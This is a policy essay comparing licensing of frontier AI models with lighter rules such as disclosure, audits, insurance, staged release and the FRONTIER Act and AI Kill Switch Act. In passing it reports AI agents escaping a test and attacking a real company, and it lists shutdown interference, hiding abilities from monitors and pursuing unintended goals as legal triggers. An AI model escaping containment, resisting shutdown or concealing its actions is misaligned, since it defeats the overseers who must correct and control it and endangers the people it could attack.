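Officials who review models can mistakenly hold back one that would have hurt nobody or approve one that causes a disaster. Because their tests are imperfect, stricter rules lower the risk of a disaster but also make officials more likely to hold back a harmless model.

People notice the harm from approving a dangerous model much more easily than the harm from holding back a useful one. If an approved model shuts down a hospital network, everyone can find out who approved it. If officials hold back a model that would have helped a researcher find a treatment sooner, the patients will probably never know. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious, while developers have a reason to be too bold, since they earn the revenue from a release and may be unable to pay for the harm.

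If dangerous models are rare, most of the models that even a good test stops will be safe. Suppose one model in 1,000 would cause a disaster, and a test catches 60 percent of dangerous models but also flags 2 percent of safe ones. If companies released 20 frontier models a year, officials would stop a safe one about every two and a half years and catch a dangerous one about every 83 years. About 97 percent of the models they stopped would be safe. This supports the complaint that licensing restricts people who would have acted well. But one disaster could do far more harm than dozens of mistaken holds, so the harm from each kind of mistake matters as well as the number of mistakes.

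### How long a delay is worth

Suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion loss. Testing would prevent 60 percent of that loss on average, and each month of delay costs the developer and its users $150 million. The expected loss is $500 million, so testing is worth $300 million and justifies a delay of up to two months.

In general, the longest worthwhile delay in months is *p × L × r ÷ c*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss, *r* is the share of the loss that testing prevents and *c* is the monthly cost of waiting. If the probability is only 1 in 10,000, testing is worth $30 million, which justifies a delay of six days. A 90-day hold would cost $450 million, which is more than testing is worth in either case, and by a much wider margin when the probability is 1 in 10,000.

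The result also changes if a similar model is available abroad. Attackers who can already download an equally capable foreign model have little reason to use the American one, especially if the foreign model has weaker safeguards. If testing the American model therefore prevents only 6 percent of the loss, the testing is worth $30 million even at the higher probability, and it again justifies a delay of six days.

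Suppose instead that the foreign model appears three months after the American one's planned release, which is about the average open-weight lag. If the risk is spread evenly over the American model's first year, testing that model makes a difference only in the first three months. Testing is then worth $75 million, enough to justify about 15 days of delay. The cost of delay also changes, because users can switch to the foreign model. They lose less, but the American developer may lose some of them permanently.

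### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows the probability. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely should use the average, about 1 in 2,000, which justifies a delay of one month. Almost all of that month comes from the higher estimate. A critic can fairly object that this method lets people justify a delay by describing a frightening enough scenario and refusing to rule it out. The best answer is to look for evidence that narrows the range, and a short test of the model is often the easiest way to get it. Uncertainty is therefore a better reason to test a model than to refuse it permanently.

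The sum also treats a disaster as just a very large loss, ignoring whether it can be undone. Officials can end a hold as soon as they learn that a model is safe, but they cannot recall published weights, which is a reason to give extra weight to the mistake of releasing a dangerous model. Barnett uses similar reasoning to argue for acting early. But delay can also do permanent damage, since ending a hold doesn't help a patient who died during it or a startup that ran out of money.

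Some people also reject putting a dollar value on rights at all. A court would not ask whether a newspaper article was worth $300 million before deciding whether the government could stop it. If releasing a model is protected speech, officials have to meet the legal test even when the cost-benefit calculation favors a delay. Patients whom a cyberattack would endanger can also object to having their rights priced.

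The U.S. Congress is nonetheless considering the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would write a version of this calculation into law. Outside inspectors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Read literally, this test compares total benefits with total expected harm, so a model can pass without precautions that are worth taking. If the model in the example had benefits worth $2 billion, it would pass with no precautions at all, even if a $10 million filter could prevent $300 million of its $500 million in expected harm. Asking whether each further precaution is worth its cost would avoid this problem.

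### Disclosure and audits

If a lighter rule would prevent the same harm, a license restricts people needlessly. It would also probably fail strict scrutiny, which requires narrow tailoring. The lightest rules require developers to explain how they manage risk but let them decide whether to release a model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of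 Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

These laws work by exposing carelessness. A company that publishes its safety rules and then breaks them can face a fine, and its customers and employees can see what it promised. But a developer could truthfully report that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

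An audit checks whether the reports are accurate. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor could not own a stake in the developer or be paid based on the result. It would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

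The bill addresses this problem in two ways. Officials would set minimum requirements for every framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge at least every six months whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department would license these inspectors rather than the models. An inspector could see unredacted records and recommend changes but could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

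The developer would still choose and pay its inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to be lenient. The bill would also make inspectors immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. An inspector's main deterrent against carelessness would be the risk of losing its license to inspect.

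### Can the government make a company describe its risks?

Disclosure laws don't stop anyone from releasing a model, so they are not prior restraints. They do compel speech, however, and a published safety report is speech whether or not a model is. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, courts use three tests for such laws:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when the government tells someone what to say, and few laws survive it.
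- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which includes advertising and sometimes other information about a product.
- A more lenient test applies to some commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws that qualify survive.

Judges disagree about which test to use. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, but it blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children, because the law made companies give opinions about what content was harmful. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

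In xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, the judge chose the intermediate test and wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case.

A report on catastrophic risk resembles the phone warning because the company is describing its own product, but it also resembles the child-safety report because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments. By that standard, a law could more safely require Larkspur to publish its test results than to declare how likely its model is to cause a disaster.

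The other objections are weaker here. Developers can usually remove trade secrets from the published version, and they still decide whether to release a model. Officials could harass a critic over its paperwork, and the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day, but officials could not use the disclosure rules to block a model's release.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act goes further, but it still lets companies release general-purpose models without a license or prior approval. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train normally has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

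The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an API or by examining the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it, restrict access to the model or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

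In Europe, a model stays on the market unless the Commission acts, whereas a licensing system usually keeps it off until officials approve it. The European system therefore protects developers from slow officials, though a company that fears a later withdrawal may still consult the Commission before it launches.

An American version would raise a speech problem only when officials restricted a particular model. Such an order could be a prior restraint, because it would stop the model from producing any more answers. Courts in the EU would instead weigh freedom of expression against public safety. On property, the developer would lose sales only after officials had found a problem. The danger of abuse is greater than with disclosure, because officials could single out a company they disliked. However, the company could challenge them in court while its competitors' models stayed available.

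Withdrawal works well for hosted models but badly for published weights. A developer can also avoid the rules by not offering its model in Europe. Europeans would then lose access to the model, but an attacker elsewhere could still use it against them.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

A law could let developers release any model if they carry enough insurance to pay for the harm it causes. An insurer that expects to lose money on a careless developer will charge the developer a higher premium, demand better precautions or refuse coverage.

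The United States already uses this approach for nuclear power. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required reactor operators to show that they can pay for accidents, but it also limits what they owe. Private insurance and a fund shared by the operators cover about $16 billion. If an accident cost more, Congress would have to decide how to compensate the victims.

The same limit would weaken the incentive for AI developers. No insurer could pay for the $500 billion loss in the earlier example. If the law required $20 billion of cover and the chance of such a loss were 1 in 1,000, a fair premium would be about $20 million. Testing that cut the risk by 60 percent would save the developer $12 million in premiums, less than the cost of a three-day delay. The same tests would reduce society's expected loss by $300 million.

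Insurance should work better for smaller and more common harms, such as fraud or a faulty medical chatbot. Insurers can learn from past claims how often these harms happen, and the developer can afford the full cost. An AI catastrophe has no past claims, so insurers would have to base premiums on guesses like those in the sum above.

Compulsory insurance leaves most decisions to the developer, but only if the developer can find an insurer. An insurer can keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it, without a hearing or an appeal. Compulsory insurance would therefore reduce the government's power to punish its critics but give a few insurance companies more power over developers.

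Insurance could also raise a speech objection if a model's premium depended on the content of its output. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's parade fee, partly because it let an official charge more when he expected a hostile crowd. A premium based on whether a model can break into networks would be easier to defend than one based on its answers to political questions.

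### Staged release

A developer can reduce the cost of waiting by letting some customers start early. Suppose these customers provide a third of the model's value. Waiting then costs $100 million a month instead of $150 million, and a $300 million benefit from testing justifies three months of waiting. The developer can also learn from actual use, which helps reveal abilities that no tester thought to look for.

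Anderljung and Hazell use the term structured access for hosting a model so that the developer can control who uses it, how much and for what. The developer might limit new customers to a few hundred requests a day, so that nobody could use the model for a large attack before the company noticed. It can also offer hosted access first and publish the weights last.

How strongly the objections apply depends on who decides when the next stage begins. If the developer decides, the government has restricted nobody, although competition may push the company to move too fast. If officials have to approve each stage, the system is a license with several steps, and the speech and property objections apply again in a milder form. A law could avoid some of these problems by setting the schedule in advance. For example, Larkspur might be restricted to a limited number of customers for 30 days and then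 expand automatically unless officials proved there was a problem.

A fixed schedule would also give officials fewer chances to play favorites, but someone would still have to choose the first customers. A lottery among qualified applicants would be fairer than a private list, although it might leave out the hospitals and software companies that most need time to repair their systems.

### The FRONTIER Act's stop orders

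A temporary stop order restricts one developer when officials have a reason to act, and leaves other developers alone. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An official could not openly use this definition to suppress a model's political opinions.

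The word "imminent" limits officials less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk qualifies even if the disaster is not close. A finished model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster might qualify if a court considered that chance "material". By contrast, Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case required near certainty.

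The bill is also unclear about foreign models. It covers help with a weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", so Larkspur could argue that a foreign model anyone can download already makes the help public. But another clause excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so officials could argue that the foreign model doesn't count.

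The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but in an emergency both could come afterwards. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show its evidence and justify the order. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. Anyone who violated an order could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

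These rules are much better than the treatment Anthropic received in June 2026. Each order would have to explain its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The bill would also forbid any federal official, including the president, to use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an improper restriction, possibly including an informal one. Officials might still avoid the bill's limits by giving a different reason, such as Lutnick's concern that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

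Court review is the weakest part of the procedure. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, which could take 45 days, unless the challenge claimed that the law itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. That narrow exception may not help a developer who objects only to a particular order. A provisional order could last three times as long as the Pentagon Papers case took, and one as short as the June controls on Anthropic could end before any court reviewed it. If releasing a model is speech, a judge could find this procedure too slow.

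Officials could also raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so only Congress could keep up with more efficient training.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would act later, after something had gone wrong. It covers AI systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off a user, stop the system from running or shut it down completely.

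The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- hiding an ability or action from the people monitoring the system
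- pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last three can justify an order before anyone is hurt. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and officials could choose a milder measure than a shutdown.

The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during the appeal. The company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington immediately, which is faster than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill sets no end date for an order, and a company that disobeyed one could owe up to $20 million a day.

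An order that follows a real incident is easier to defend than one based on a forecast. The owner can't say that nobody has shown any danger, and officials have less room to invent one. But by then the harm may already have happened. The bill covers companies that offer AI through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only published weights. Even if it did, a shutdown couldn't stop the copies people had already downloaded. A new model might also escape the bill in its first year if officials treated it as a separate product with no revenue from the year before, although the department could change the definition.

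Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The bill might not have applied to that breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model. The government could argue that the breach fell outside the test once the agents had attacked a real company, but it would still have to show that OpenAI offered the model to others.

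### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was trying to pass it before the new Congress took office in January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

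The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is how far it should override state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, published a new plan on November 19 that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not released the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

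Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the states' position will have more support there in January. But President Trump can still veto bills Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

### How the alternatives compare with a license

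The table assumes that releasing a model counts as speech under American law.

| Rule | Speech | Property | Freedom to choose | Abuse of power | Main weakness against harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Compels speech but is not a prior restraint | Small loss if secrets stay private | Developer decides | Officials can harass a critic with fines | Developer can report a danger and release anyway |
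| Power to withdraw a model, as in the EU | Restraint only when officials act | Loss only after officials find a problem | Developer decides first | Officials can single out a company | Cannot reach published copies |
| Liability with insurance | Mild, unless price depends on opinions | Cost of premiums | Developer decides if it can get cover | Power moves to insurers | Largest losses exceed any cover |
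| Required staged release | Delays some users' access | Loses some early sales | Some users have to wait | Officials may favor certain users | Offers little control once weights are public |
| Temporary stop order | Prior restraint that needs fast court review | Usually a temporary loss | Developer decides until officials step in | Officials can target one company | Officials must learn of the danger in time |
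| License | Prior restraint, but lawful with good safeguards | Loss from every delay or refusal | Officials decide for everyone | Officials can block a model by doing nothing | Tests miss some dangers, and foreign models remain |

The lighter rules can also support each other. Disclosure and audits can give officials the evidence they need for a stop order, and insurance can pay for harms too small to justify one. A supporter of licensing therefore has to show what a license would add to these rules combined, which is harder than showing that each rule has a gap.

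### Dangers that only a restraint before release can reach

The clearest case for early intervention is a developer about to publish weights that would let strangers carry out a serious attack. Once people have downloaded them, no fine, insurance policy or kill switch can remove the danger. A hosted model could also do permanent harm in its first few hours, before the developer noticed and cut off access. Such harm is most likely with network attacks.

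The government could restrain publication without requiring a license. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could block publication if officials learned of the danger beforehand. They might not, because the bill lets a developer publish its safety report at the same time as the model. The largest developers would have inspectors who already knew about the model, and the bill treats releasing weights as a change that requires a new risk assessment. But a developer that trained a model above the threshold would not need an inspector if it spent less than $10 billion in three years.

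A license would close this gap, because developers would have to apply even when nobody suspected their models. That requirement is the main advantage of a license over a stop order, but it also makes many harmless developers wait. A law could close most of the gap with a smaller restriction by requiring two weeks' notice and a set of test results before anyone published the weights of a frontier model. Officials who found a danger would then have time to issue a stop order, and if they did nothing, the developer could publish.

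The case for any of these restraints is weaker if the model would make an existing danger only slightly worse, or if the model is hosted and its harms would appear gradually enough for the developer to correct it.

### Dangers that arise earlier

A license that applies only at release comes too late for some dangers. Thieves can steal weights as soon as training produces them, and AI agents can escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Barnett is particularly concerned about models that can do AI research. A company could use such a model to develop more dangerous ones without ever releasing it. He adds that developers would have strong reasons to build such a model, and that its danger might be less obvious than that of a model that can attack people directly.

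The FRONTIER Act covers more of this period than most licensing proposals do. Large developers would have to protect their model weights and send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Inspectors would examine internal use at the very large companies, and a stop order could apply to it. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

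The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would halt training as well as release. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers could not train or modify these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The Act would prevent dangers that a release license misses, but it would also stop work on many models that there is no reason to fear.

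The earlier the government acts, the less it knows about the model. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes this among the factors lawmakers should weigh and notes that rules aimed further upstream are blunter. A ban on training must treat a future medical assistant and a future hacking tool alike if both need the same amount of computation. A rule about securing weights or isolating test agents is much more precise, because it controls the dangerous practice and lets the training continue.

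The speech objection is weaker against rules on training and internal use than against rules on release. The property objection can be stronger if a developer is barred from using its own model. The risk of surveillance also grows, because officials or inspectors need to see engineers' daily work as well as the finished product.

A ban on training also has less support in Congress than a power to shut systems down. In October 2026 Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, both backed a kill switch but rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie said a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop. This is a strong argument against a unilateral American pause, but a much weaker one against requiring American companies to guard their model weights, since a stolen model could help Chinese developers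 catch up.
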